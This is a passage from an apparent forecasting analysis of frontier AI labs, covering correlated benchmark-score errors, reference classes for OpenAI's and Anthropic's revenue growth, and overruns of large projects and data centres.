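The expected score is the forecaster's prediction. C is the common factor, here a surprise that moves every lab's score by the same number of points. Lᵢ is the lab-specific component, which affects only lab i. Suppose C has a standard deviation of 4 points, each lab's L has a standard deviation of 3, and all of them are independent and normally distributed. Their variances add, so one lab's score has a standard deviation of √(16 + 9) = 5 points. The 90% range is 1.645 × 5, or ±8.2 points around the expected score.

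A forecaster who looks only at how far apart the labs are today will get a much narrower range. When we subtract one lab's surprise from another's, the common factor cancels:

(C + L₁) − (C + L₂) = L₁ − L₂

The spread between labs on one date therefore measures only the lab-specific component. That spread would be about 3 points whether C had raised every lab by ten points or by none. A 90% range based on it would be ±4.9 points (1.645 × 3) but would contain the outcome only about 68% of the time. Adding more labs doesn't help, because C cancels out of every comparison between labs.

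The forecast of 170 to 181 for OpenAI in December 2027 has this weakness, because its width depends only on how far OpenAI's rivals are from the trend line.

The cancellation helps in forecasting the gap between two labs. With the same numbers, the gap has a standard deviation of 3 × √2 = 4.2 points and a 90% range of ±7.0. If each lab's score were just as uncertain but the labs were independent, the range would be ±11.6. So for a given uncertainty about each lab, dependence makes it easier to predict which lab will be ahead.

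### The effective number of labs

Dependence also limits what the labs' average can tell a forecaster. Suppose each lab's forecast error has variance σ² and any two labs' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n errors combines n variances with n(n − 1) covariances:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For independent labs it would be σ²/n. The effective number of labs is the number of independent labs whose average would be equally uncertain:

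effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Six labs with a correlation of 0.8 count as 6/5, or 1.2, independent labs. As the number of labs grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at 0.8 it never exceeds 1.25.

| Correlation of errors | 3 labs | 6 labs | 20 labs | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
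| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

Statisticians have studied this problem in combining expert opinions. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated upper bounds on the precision of a set of correlated estimates and found that these bounds "tend to be remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, explained the result geometrically and described the information added by one more correlated expert as "usually very little".

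In the example with a spread of 4 points for the common factor and 3 for each lab's own variation, the correlation between labs is the common factor's share of the variance, 16/25 or 0.64, and six labs count as 1.4 independent ones. This matters most when the forecaster doesn't know what a normal year looks like and has to estimate it from one year's results. The six labs' average gain includes that year's common factor, and the lab being forecast will face next year's, which is also unknown. The variance is therefore 25 for the new outcome plus 25/1.43, or 17.5, for the estimated average, which gives a 90% range of ±10.7 points. A forecaster who treated the six labs as independent draws with a spread of 3 points would report ±5.3, half the correct width.

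The effective number of labs applies to averages. All six labs still count as evidence about how much labs differ from one another, because the common factor cancels out of those differences.

### Which correlation to use

ρ has to be the correlation between forecast errors, meaning each outcome minus what the forecaster predicted beforehand. It is easy to calculate the correlation between the labs' scores by mistake, and this will nearly always be close to 1 because the scores all rise. Suppose two labs each gain 14 points a year, and their scores deviate from that path independently with a standard deviation of 3 points. Over five yearly scores, the correlation between the two labs would be about 0.98. Yet the errors of a forecaster who knew the path would be uncorrelated, and the two labs would count as two.

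The right value of ρ also depends on the question. In a forecast of labs' scores, an unexpected change in the whole field's pace pushes all the errors in the same direction. In a forecast of each lab's distance from the frontier, that change largely cancels out, and ρ could be close to zero.

A forecaster can't estimate ρ for a forecast of scores from the labs' distances from Epoch AI's trend line. Epoch AI fitted the line in September 2026 to the same two years that the distances cover, so the line already includes any surprise that lifted the whole field. To measure ρ, a forecaster would need predictions that someone made, or could have made, before the results were known.

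### Where the rank bound fails

Counting ranks gave the sixth of six exchangeable labs a 67% chance of falling within the range of the other five. That chance stays the same under dependence if the common factor shifts all six scores by the same amount, because the shift doesn't change their order. This could apply, for example, when five labs have reported their results for 2027 and the sixth has not.

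More often, forecasters have five labs' gains from 2026 and want to bound a sixth lab's gain in 2027. The first five gains share the common factor for 2026, while the sixth will contain the one for 2027, so the six gains are no longer exchangeable. If the two years' common factors are independent, with a spread of 4 points, and the variation specific to each lab has a spread of 3 points, the chance that the sixth gain lies within the range of the first five drops from 67% to about 40%.

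The 75% chance calculated for OpenAI from seven rivals therefore applies, at best, to OpenAI's distance from the trend line in December 2027, not to its score.

### This lab or any lab

The chance that at least one lab reaches a milestone depends on how correlated the labs' results are. Suppose each of six labs has a 20% chance of reaching some score by a given date. If their results are independent, the chance that none succeeds is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so the chance that at least one does is 74%. The middle rows of this table assume that the scores are normally distributed, with the same correlation between every pair of labs.

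| Dependence between the six labs | Chance that at least one reaches the milestone |
|---|---|
| Independent | 74% |
| Correlation of 0.64 | 46% |
| Correlation of 0.8 | 38% |
| Complete dependence | 20% |

The effective number of labs gives the wrong answer here because the formula measures the uncertainty of an average, while this question is about the best result among the six labs. With a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 1.2, and 1 − 0.8^1.2 is 23%, well below the 38% in the table.

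Forecasters often need to work in the opposite direction, from the whole field to a single lab, because many published forecasts estimate when at least one lab will reach a milestone. Suppose such a forecast gives 60% for a field of six similar labs. Each lab's chance is 14% if the labs are independent, 60% if they always succeed together, and only 10% if just one can succeed, as in a race for an exclusive contract. A forecast for the field is therefore little help in forecasting one lab until someone specifies how the labs depend on each other. A lab that is clearly ahead will also have a higher chance than a typical member of the group.

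For a given total spread, dependence between labs also reduces the leading lab's expected lead over the average lab. The best of six independent normal draws is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. If the total standard deviation is 5 points and there is no common factor, the leading lab is expected to finish 6.3 points above the average lab. If a common factor accounts for part of that spread and the lab-specific standard deviation is only 3 points, the expected lead is 3.8 points.

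### Estimating the common factor from the labs' records

A factor model estimates the common factor from data. It relaxes the assumption that a shock affects every lab equally:

error of lab i in period t = bᵢ × Fₜ + Lᵢₜ

F is the common factor in each period and b is a lab's sensitivity to it. In a shortage of Nvidia chips, for example, Google might have a lower b than its rivals. A second factor could represent shocks that affect only the Chinese labs, such as export controls.

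Estimating how much the common factor F varies from year to year requires a long record, because adding labs only improves the estimate of F in a given year. With two periods, even if the forecaster could observe F exactly, a 90% confidence interval for its standard deviation would run from about half the estimate to sixteen times the estimate. With ten periods, the interval would narrow to between 0.7 and 1.6 times the estimate. But ten half-year periods take five years, and reasoning models appeared only in September 2024. Dividing the record into months doesn't solve this, since most labs release a better model only every few months.

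Another remedy is to test forecasting methods by hiding every lab's results after some date, forecasting them, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. This is fairer than hiding each lab in turn and predicting it from the others in the same period, which tests only the lab-specific component because the other labs' results reveal the common factor. In the running example with six labs, the typical error would be 3.3 points when predicting one lab from the others in the same period, but 6.5 points when forecasting next year's gain from this year's average.

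The frontier rose 6 points a year before September 2024 and 14 points a year afterwards. A forecaster who had extended the old trend for two years from then would have put the frontier about 16 points too low. By comparison, the seven rivals' gaps in August 2026 had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. One large break is a poor basis for estimating a typical error, but a test that held out one lab at a time would have missed it.

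### Grouping labs by descent

Labs that adopt the same published method, or train on the same rival's outputs, raise a difficulty that anthropologists call Galton's problem. In 1888, Edward Tylor compared rules of marriage and descent in some 350 cultures and argued that societies shift from the maternal to the paternal line as they become more complex. Francis Galton objected that many of these cultures could have borrowed their customs from each other or inherited them from the same ancestors. *Parasites and politics* recounts Galton's view that traits from a common source are copies of one original.

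Biologists have a well-known solution to the problem of dependence between related species. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, pointed out that eight species in four pairs of close relatives carry little more information than four independent points. In his worst case, 40 species form two groups of 20 close relatives and count as "more nearly 3 than 40" points. An ordinary regression on his simulated data for these species found a significant relationship between two traits, but there was none within either group.

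Felsenstein's method uses the differences between related species. The difference between two species that recently split from a common ancestor depends only on what happened after the split, so it is independent of the difference between any other such pair. Felsenstein divides each difference by its expected standard deviation, which grows with the square root of the time since the split. He then replaces the pair with a weighted average and repeats the process further down the tree, so eight species yield seven independent differences.

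Rank statistics offer little protection against dependence, since a rank correlation on the data for the 40 species was also nearly significant. Random sampling doesn't help either. Felsenstein notes that if two ancestral species each produce 100 nearly identical descendants, anyone who samples 50 of the 200 is still in effect sampling two species. For the same reason, a forecaster gains little by adding ten start-ups that all fine-tune the same open-weight model.

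The method requires a detailed family tree and a specific model of how traits change, as Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019) explain in *Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology*. *Shedding light on the ‘dark side’ of phylogenetic comparative methods* says that researchers often fail to check such assumptions properly. The assumptions are doubtful for AI labs, since a lab can learn from several rivals at once.

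A more basic limitation is that the method removes what related labs have in common, which a forecast of next year's score has to estimate. The method could help answer whether labs with more compute get better results, because that question concerns differences between labs, but it cannot show how fast the whole field will move.

A cruder approach is to count each family of labs once. If the forecaster replaces Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek with their average gap in August 2026, the reference class for OpenAI shrinks from seven cases to five. The observed range stays at 2.0 to 9.3 points below the line, but OpenAI's chance of landing inside it, by the rank calculation, falls from 75% to 67%. The 90% normal range for December 2027 widens slightly, from 170–181 to 169–183, and still leaves out uncertainty about the trend.

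Research on countries suggests that such groupings remove only part of the dependence. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated data for 236 nations in which neighbours resembled each other but the two variables studied had no causal connection. A standard test should give a false positive 5% of the time. When neighbours strongly resembled each other, it gave one up to 77% of the time, and the rate stayed above 50% after the researchers controlled for latitude, longitude or language family.

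Claessens and colleagues also reanalysed twelve published relationships using measures of how close each pair of nations is in geography and language. Half of the twelve were then compatible with no association. A similar analysis of labs would need a measure of how much each pair has copied each other, hired each other's staff and shared suppliers. Nobody has published such a measure, and grouping labs as "US" or "Chinese" is a crude substitute.

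### Taking the uncertainty from other technologies

The labs' history is too short to show how much the common factor varies, so a forecaster can look at how far trends in other technologies have strayed from their forecasts. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) does this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and DNA sequencing.

They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random surprise, and that the surprises accumulate. To forecast τ years ahead, they took the latest value and added τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly surprises, then

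variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the brackets comes from new surprises during the τ years of the forecast. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope, which adds up with every year of the forecast. With five years of data (m = 5), the bracket equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 10 for five years and 100 for twenty. For forecasts more than m years ahead, uncertainty about the slope contributes more than the new surprises.

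Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts from past years, each using only the five preceding yearly changes and looking up to twenty years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's own estimated K to pool volatile technologies with steady ones. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to one year's surprise tending to carry over into the next, and the formula fit well once they allowed for it. They did not model structural breaks, but the pooled errors include the effects of those that occurred.

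The pooled record also has weaknesses. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, so the record underrepresents technologies that stagnated. Galton's problem also applies here, because 39 of the remaining 53 are chemicals or metals from Farmer and Lafond's chemical category. Many of the same shocks probably affected their prices, so the 53 technologies provide less evidence than 53 independent cases would.

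Still, the method gives a rough idea of how much to widen the forecast for OpenAI. It suits ECI because ECI points behave somewhat like the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The frontier's trend is 14.2 points a year, based on about two years of data, so m is 2. Two years is too short to estimate K from the frontier's own record, because Farmer and Lafond's formula for an estimated K requires m to be greater than 3.

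The forecaster can instead estimate K from the 53 technologies, where faster improvement went with larger surprises. Among the five that improved fastest, the ratio of K to the yearly rate of improvement ranged from 0.48 for transistors to 0.99 for DNA sequencing. The same ratios would give the frontier a K of 7 to 14 points a year. One year ahead, the standard deviation of the common factor is K × √1.5. When this is combined with the spread of the rivals' gaps, the 90% range for OpenAI widens from ±5 points to ±14 with the lowest ratio and ±29 with the highest.

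The upper figure is hard to believe given how steadily the frontier has risen since September 2024. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a record-setting model was ±5 points at a horizon of four months. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, that corresponds to a K of about 5 points and would give OpenAI a range of ±11. But those two years contain no break like the one that preceded them. A range of ±11 to ±14 seems reasonable. That is more than twice as wide as the range from the rivals' gaps alone.

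With a margin of ±11, the class forecast for December 2027 runs from 165 to 186. OpenAI's best model had already scored 169 in October 2026, and a lab's best score can't go down within one edition of the index, so in practice only the upper end has changed.

The forecast can start from either the trend line or Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174. Farmer and Lafond's model starts from the latest value, which they found more accurate on average than a fitted trend line for technology costs, especially over short horizons. Starting from Fable 5.2's score raises OpenAI's range by about six points, to between 171 and 192. But that score may be above the line partly because of estimation error, which won't persist, so the best starting point is probably between the line and Fable 5.2's score.

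## What do fast-growing companies say about a lab's revenue?

A forecaster can compare a lab's revenue with that of companies outside AI, which gives a much larger reference class than the few rival labs. ECI scores don't allow this, because companies outside AI don't have them. But very few companies of any kind have grown as fast as OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The search for precedents

In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow from $13 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2028. It expected revenue to grow by a factor of 2.3 in 2026, 2 in 2027 and 1.6 in 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (October 2025) looks for US companies that had grown this fast in the past fifty years without relying on mergers.

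Four companies had grown from less than $1 billion in revenue to more than $10 billion in three years. They were Google (2002–2005), Uber (2014–2017), the gas exporter Cheniere Energy (2015–2018) and the vaccine maker Moderna, whose sales jumped in 2021 because of the pandemic. OpenAI's growth up to 2025 was therefore rare but not new. Of the four earlier companies, only Google later reached $100 billion.

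Seven companies had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within a decade. Tesla and Meta took seven years, Nvidia, Apple and Amazon eight, Walmart nine and Google ten. Their median growth was 1.3-fold a year, whereas OpenAI planned to make the same increase in three years by almost doubling its revenue every year.

Epoch AI also looked for companies that had more than doubled their revenue in one year, starting from above $10 billion. Nvidia had done it twice, Gilead Sciences once with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere once when gas prices spiked. Gilead's and Cheniere's revenue then levelled off and fell over the following two years. Epoch AI concluded that, on the outside view, OpenAI would "probably not" meet its projection.

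### Why the record was a weak upper bound

No US company had taken less than seven years, but this record comes from only seven cases. The rank calculation gives an exchangeable eighth company a one in eight chance of beating it, possibly by a wide margin.

The record also depended on how thorough the search was. Epoch AI had no complete database of company revenue, so it found cases largely by asking three AI models and checked some of the answers by hand. Including companies abroad broke the record, because ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, grew from $10 billion to $100 billion in the five years from 2019 to 2024.

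The choice of thresholds also matters. Nvidia took eight years to grow from $10 billion to the upper threshold, which made OpenAI's plan look impossible. But nearly all of that growth came in two years near the end, when Nvidia's revenue more than doubled twice from about $28 billion, showing that a company could double repeatedly at that size.

The seven companies also can't show how often such growth happens, because Epoch AI chose them for having reached $100 billion. To avoid this problem, the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin groups companies by their starting sales, including companies that stagnated, and counts how often each rate of growth followed. Rapid growth is uncommon even among smaller companies. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) call it "extremely rare" for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue to grow by over 100%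 a year.

OpenAI was tripling its revenue each year when it passed $10 billion, while Google was only doubling when it reached that level. A forecaster who knows this can't treat OpenAI as a typical large company. Restricting the reference class to companies that grew as fast leaves almost no cases besides Moderna.

### Is the record getting shorter?

FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) uses a different list of companies, those whose revenue grew from $1 billion to $100 billion. Microsoft took 28 years from 1990, Amazon 18 from 1997, Google 14 from 2003, Facebook 11 from 2009 and ByteDance 6 from 2017. FutureSearch estimated that the time required was falling by about 40% per decade. If this trend is real, a company that passed $1 billion in 2023, as OpenAI did, should need a little over four years.

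Part of the trend comes from the way the list was made. A company that passed $1 billion in 1990 could take up to 35 years to reach $100 billion and still be on the list in 2025, but one that passed $1 billion in 2017 had to get there within eight years. Slower companies from 2017 may reach $100 billion in the 2030s, and adding them would make the trend less steep. Inflation and economic growth also make a fixed threshold easier to reach over time. Although the list is good evidence that a company can now grow this fast, it is weak evidence that successful companies typically do.

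### What the labs earned in 2026

Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026 in a registration statement, which a US company files before selling shares to the public. It added third-quarter results on 2 November. OpenAI has not published accounts, so its figures come from what it told investors and from unnamed sources.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2024 | $3.7 billion | $0.39 billion |
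| Revenue in 2025 | about $13 billion (expected) | $4.59 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion |
| Run rate, September 2026 | almost $50 billion | $71 billion |
| Run rate, October 2026 | not reported | $81 billion |

Only Anthropic's annual figures should be treated as audited, since US rules don't require an audit of the quarterly accounts in such a filing. OpenAI's quarterly figures come from Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) and Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Anthropic's last two run rates come from a company document described in El Balad's *Goldman Sachs expects a huge jump in Anthropic's revenue to $600 billion*.

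The three measures differ widely for the same company. Anthropic's run rate was $71 billion in September, but its revenue over the preceding four quarters was only $35.3 billion. That total is the $33.24 billion that Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports for January to September 2026, plus about $2.05 billion for the last quarter of 2025. The second figure is Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 minus the $2.545 billion that ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives for that year's first nine months.

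The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI leaves such sales out. These sales made up almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Press reports had first put OpenAI's September run rate near $70 billion, but a source told Reuters that this higher figure came mainly from an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic. If that adjustment was sound, the two labs had almost the same run rate in September, although the table shows Anthropic more than $20 billion ahead.

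### How sharply did Anthropic slow down?

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and 47% from the second to the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without the lower prices and discounts, growth would have been about 52%, so they account for little of the slowdown.

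Hindustan Times reports that Meta and Microsoft, two very large Anthropic customers, have been pushing staff to use in-house tools, and that many companies now limit their engineers' spending on AI. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, has risen tenfold since early August. These changes matter a great deal to Anthropic because much of its growth came from existing customers. Its net revenue retention, which measures how existing customers' spending changes, was about 900%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

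Quarterly growth is slow to show a change of pace because it compares one three-month average with another. Run rates show the timing better. Anthropic's run rate was about $65 billion in July, according to a source, and $71 billion in September. That is growth of 4.5% a month, or only 14% a quarter, so the summer slowdown was sharper than the 47% suggests. In October the run rate rose by 14% in one month. Over a year, the summer's pace would multiply revenue by 1.7 and October's by almost five, so a forecaster shouldn't extend either for long.

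### Which precedents have the labs passed?

Anthropic's revenue grew from $0.39 billion in 2024 to more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It took less than two years to make a jump that took Google, Uber and Cheniere three years. Of Epoch AI's four cases, only Moderna grew at a comparable rate.

OpenAI has probably joined the companies that more than doubled their annual revenue from above $10 billion. Its revenue in the second and third quarters of 2026 totaled $16.7 billion. If it made at least $5 billion in the first quarter, based on its pace at the start of the year, and continues at September's pace in the fourth, its 2026 revenue will be about $34 billion. That would be 2.6 times the $13 billion expected for 2025, more than the 2.3-fold growth it projected.

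The record for the fastest growth from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue still stood in December 2026, and neither lab has earned $100 billion in a year. Sources told Reuters that Anthropic would reach a run rate of $100 billion by the end of December, but reaching that run rate would not break a record for annual revenue.

Anthropic will probably break the record for the fastest growth from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue in 2027. It would earn $20.25 billion in the last quarter of 2026 if it continued at October's pace. If its revenue then grew 1.4-fold a year, it would earn just over $100 billion in 2027. Epoch AI counts from the year when a company's revenue was closest to $10 billion, which for Anthropic is 2025, so Anthropic would have taken two years. FutureSearch's trend would have predicted about four years for the larger increase from $1 billion to $100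 billion.

### Customers moving between the two labs

Some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI, which it can't do again. You and Bye therefore added the two labs' run rates, so that customers switching between them wouldn't change the total. The combined run rate tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Switching can't explain most of the two labs' growth.

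The same check also applies to Anthropic's slowdown. If customers had simply moved to OpenAI, the two labs' combined growth should not have slowed. Their combined revenue rose 48%, from $18.3 billion in the second quarter to $27.0 billion in the third. These reports omit OpenAI's first-quarter revenue, but it was probably between $5 billion and the $6.7 billion of the second quarter, which would put combined growth from the first quarter to the second between 60% and 88%. Combined growth therefore slowed too, so switching was at most part of the cause.

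The check adds figures that the companies calculate differently, which affects growth less than the total as long as the share of cloud sales stays about the same. It also misses customers who leave both labs, such as those who switch to in-house tools or Chinese models. Forecasting Anthropic alone requires multiplying the combined total by Anthropic's share, which has changed quickly. Anthropic grew much faster than OpenAI in the second quarter but at about the same rate in the third, when Anthropic grew 47%.

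### Forecasting a company that has left its class

If a lab outgrows every company in its reference class, the class was a poor description of its growth so far, and the forecaster has to decide how much weight to move to the lab's own record. That record doesn't show that the lab can keep growing at the same rate.

Suppose that in late 2025 a forecaster gave a 90% chance that OpenAI would grow like earlier large companies and a 10% chance that it would keep to its own trend. Suppose also that growth of 2.5-fold or more in 2026 had a 1% chance in the first case and a 50% chance in the second. After seeing that growth, the forecaster would put the probability of the second case at

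0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.85

These numbers are invented, but the result shows that one extreme year can reverse a strong initial opinion. This happens only if the forecaster had left some probability for growth outside the class instead of treating the record as a hard limit.

OpenAI's past growth has predicted its later revenue very well so far. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) estimated growth of 3.2-fold a year, ending with a run rate of $13 billion in August 2025. Extending that trend gives $42 billion for August 2026 and about $50 billion for the end of September, both very close to what OpenAI reported. The trend gives $67 billion for the end of December, and OpenAI expects $70 billion by then, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (2026).

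A company's own trend can still break without warning. Epoch AI's statistical fit placed a break at the end of 2023, when OpenAI's growth dropped from almost 14-fold a year to about threefold. Anthropic's trend is close to a limit on size. The company says its run rate grew more than tenfold in each of the three years to early 2026. Another tenfold year from $9 billion would bring it to about $90 billion at the end of 2026, which now looks likely. A further tenfold year would bring it to $900 billion, more than the roughly $830 billion in sales that analysts expect Amazon to make in 2026.

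The old class is still useful for estimating how growth slows. You and Bye describe one plausible path, in which growth falls from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50%, and finally to the 20–30% typical of mature technology giants. They also describe an alternative in which each new level of capability leads to another round of adoption, as coding agents did from late 2025. Many companies in the class slowed down, but none of them could automate a large part of office work. A forecaster should therefore expect growth to slow but be much less certain about when the slowdown will start.

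### Forecasts still open

Two people told the Reuters journalist Echo Wang that Anthropic expects revenue of about $190–200 billion in 2028. To test this forecast against the reference class, the table applies a constant growth rate to a starting figure of $20.25 billion in the last quarter of 2026.

| Growth per year from the end of 2026 | Where the rate comes from | Revenue in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
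| None | October's run rate continues | $81 billion |
| 1.3-fold | Median of the seven companies | $124 billion |
| 1.7-fold | Rate needed for Anthropic's projection | $194 billion |
| 2-fold | Slightly below Nvidia's two best years | $255 billion |
| 3-fold | Slightly below OpenAI's trend since 2024 | $506 billion |

To meet its projection, Anthropic would have to grow at about the pace it did between July and September 2026, its slowest recent stretch. That pace is far above the median for the seven companies but below what Nvidia achieved for two years, although Nvidia started from about half of Anthropic's 2026 revenue. The projection is therefore ambitious but not unprecedented, and it compares better with past cases than OpenAI's projection did when Epoch AI examined it.

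The lower rows deserve weight because, of the three companies Epoch AI found doubling from above $10 billion, only Nvidia doubled again, and the other two later shrank. One of those two depended on a single drug and the other on the price of gas, so they are imperfect comparisons, but Anthropic also sells essentially one product. A range of $80–255 billion covers everything from no further growth to two years of doubling. The class has too few cases to support a precise probability for that range.

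Analysts mostly forecast faster growth than the reference class suggests. AktienCheck's *Anthropic Aktie* reports that 13 analysts expect revenue of between $105 billion and $154 billion for 2027, so even the lowest forecast would break the $100 billion record. It also reports that the bank Oppenheimer forecasts $275.1 billion for 2028, which requires revenue to slightly more than double each year. CNA's *New Street starts Anthropic coverage with 'buy' rating* reports that New Street Research forecasts a rise from $53 billion in 2026 to $505 billion in 2030, almost tenfold in four years. The seven companies took seven to ten years to grow that much from a base about a fifth as large.

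Some of these forecasters had a commercial interest in their forecasts. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank for Anthropic's share sale, gave a potential investor a revenue forecast of over $600 billion for 2030. But its forecast of $52 billion for 2026 is cautious, because it leaves less than $19 billion for the fourth quarter, which is below October's pace. Meeting it would therefore be little evidence that the bold 2030 forecast is right.

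Sceptics have also compared Anthropic with other companies. The newsletter econjared calculated that Anthropic would need annual revenue of $519 billion by 2031 to justify a valuation of $2 trillion, more than 14 times what Google earned five years after it went public. That implies Google earned less than $37 billion, an amount Anthropic had nearly reached before its listing. Because companies go public at very different sizes, comparing their growth from the same starting revenue is more informative than comparing it from their listing dates. The newsletter also assumed a higher valuation than Anthropic received when it listed on 19 November, which was around $1.5 trillion according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

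OpenAI's projection of about $100 billion for 2028 now looks much easier to meet. Starting from September's run rate of almost $50 billion, meeting it would require growth of about 1.5-fold a year. If OpenAI reaches $70 billion by the end of December, the required growth falls to less than 1.3-fold a year, slightly below the median of the seven companies. FutureSearch's forecast from May 2025 also can't be settled yet. FutureSearch predicted that OpenAI would have a run rate of $39 billion in mid-2027, with an 80% range of $11–70 billion. OpenAI passed the central estimate almost a year early and expects to reach the top of the range six months early.

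## What do earlier large projects and technology races say about schedules and leads?

Revenue helps a lab pay for computing power, but the lab gets that power only when a data centre opens. An announced opening date is a plan, so a forecaster can ask how far similar projects have missed their targets. Earlier technology races can help a forecaster judge how long a lab's lead will last, because they show how long others took to catch up with whoever was first.

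### How far large projects overrun

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared the estimated and actual costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types. They used each project's estimate from the final investment decision and adjusted for inflation. The table shows some of the types.

| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
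|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors attribute the differences to modularity. A solar farm repeats one small unit many thousands of times, so builders learn quickly and a fault in one unit doesn't affect the others, whereas a nuclear plant is mostly a one-off design. Flyvbjerg had argued in *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) that repetition makes building faster as well as cheaper, citing a programme in Nepal that finished years early by repeating its designs across buildings and districts.

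To test the idea, the 2026 study classed solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines as modular. Those 612 projects overran by 12% on average, compared with 54% for the other 10,399. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no measure of modularity, and the four types they chose were the four with the lowest average overruns, so the modular group was certain to have the lower average.

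IT projects also make up more than half of the comparison group. The average overrun of the other types is about 33%. The study estimates that the comparison group's tail is heavy enough to make the average overrun infinite, but this is probably due to IT too. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues found in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* that IT was the only one of the 23 types with a tail that heavy.

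### The record of IT projects

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, compared the estimated and actual costs of 4,677 IT projects. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. The worst overrun was on a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

For the 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the fitted power law gives

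P(cost exceeds x times the estimate) = (x/2)^−1.3

The formula gives a project that has already cost twice its budget a 41% chance of reaching four times the budget and a 5% chance of reaching twenty times. Overruns above ten times the budget were even more common than the formula predicts.

The average overrun comes mostly from a minority of projects. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 18% of IT projects exceed their budgets by more than half, and these overrun by 447% on average. They would add 80 percentage points to the average for all projects, more than the 73% in the table. If both figures describe the same projects, the other 82% must have come in slightly under budget on average.

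The average also varies a lot between samples. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average overrun of only 27% in an earlier sample of 1,471 projects.

Delays matter more than cost overruns for forecasting a lab's release dates, and their distribution has a thinner tail. The 2022 study had schedules for 962 projects. Among those that ran more than 8% late, the fitted curve implies that half took at least 46% longer than planned and a tenth took almost three times as long. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) found that public-sector IT projects took 24% longer than expected on average. At that rate, a model planned to take six months would take about seven and a half.

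The real record is probably worse. Only 29 of the 367 firms that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached shared their data, and firms that keep good records may also manage projects better. The study also left out cancelled projects.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns occur when one component's problems spread to others. They simulated a system of 300 components, gave one a random overrun and passed that overrun on to every component linked to it. Across 5,000 runs, the total overruns followed a power law. This shows that spreading problems could produce extreme overruns, but the simulation linked one component to 75 others and another to 25, so some of the unevenness in the results came from its design.

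### Have AI data centres opened on time?

Data centres are not among the 23 project types, but Epoch AI tracks the largest ones through satellite images, permits and company statements. In late 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast when five US sites would reach one gigawatt (GW) of total power. Total power includes cooling and is typically about 1.3 times the power of the computing equipment (IT power). The table compares four of those forecasts with Epoch AI's July 2026 figures.

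| Site | Forecast month for 1 GW | IT power, July 2026 | Approximate total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.35 GW |
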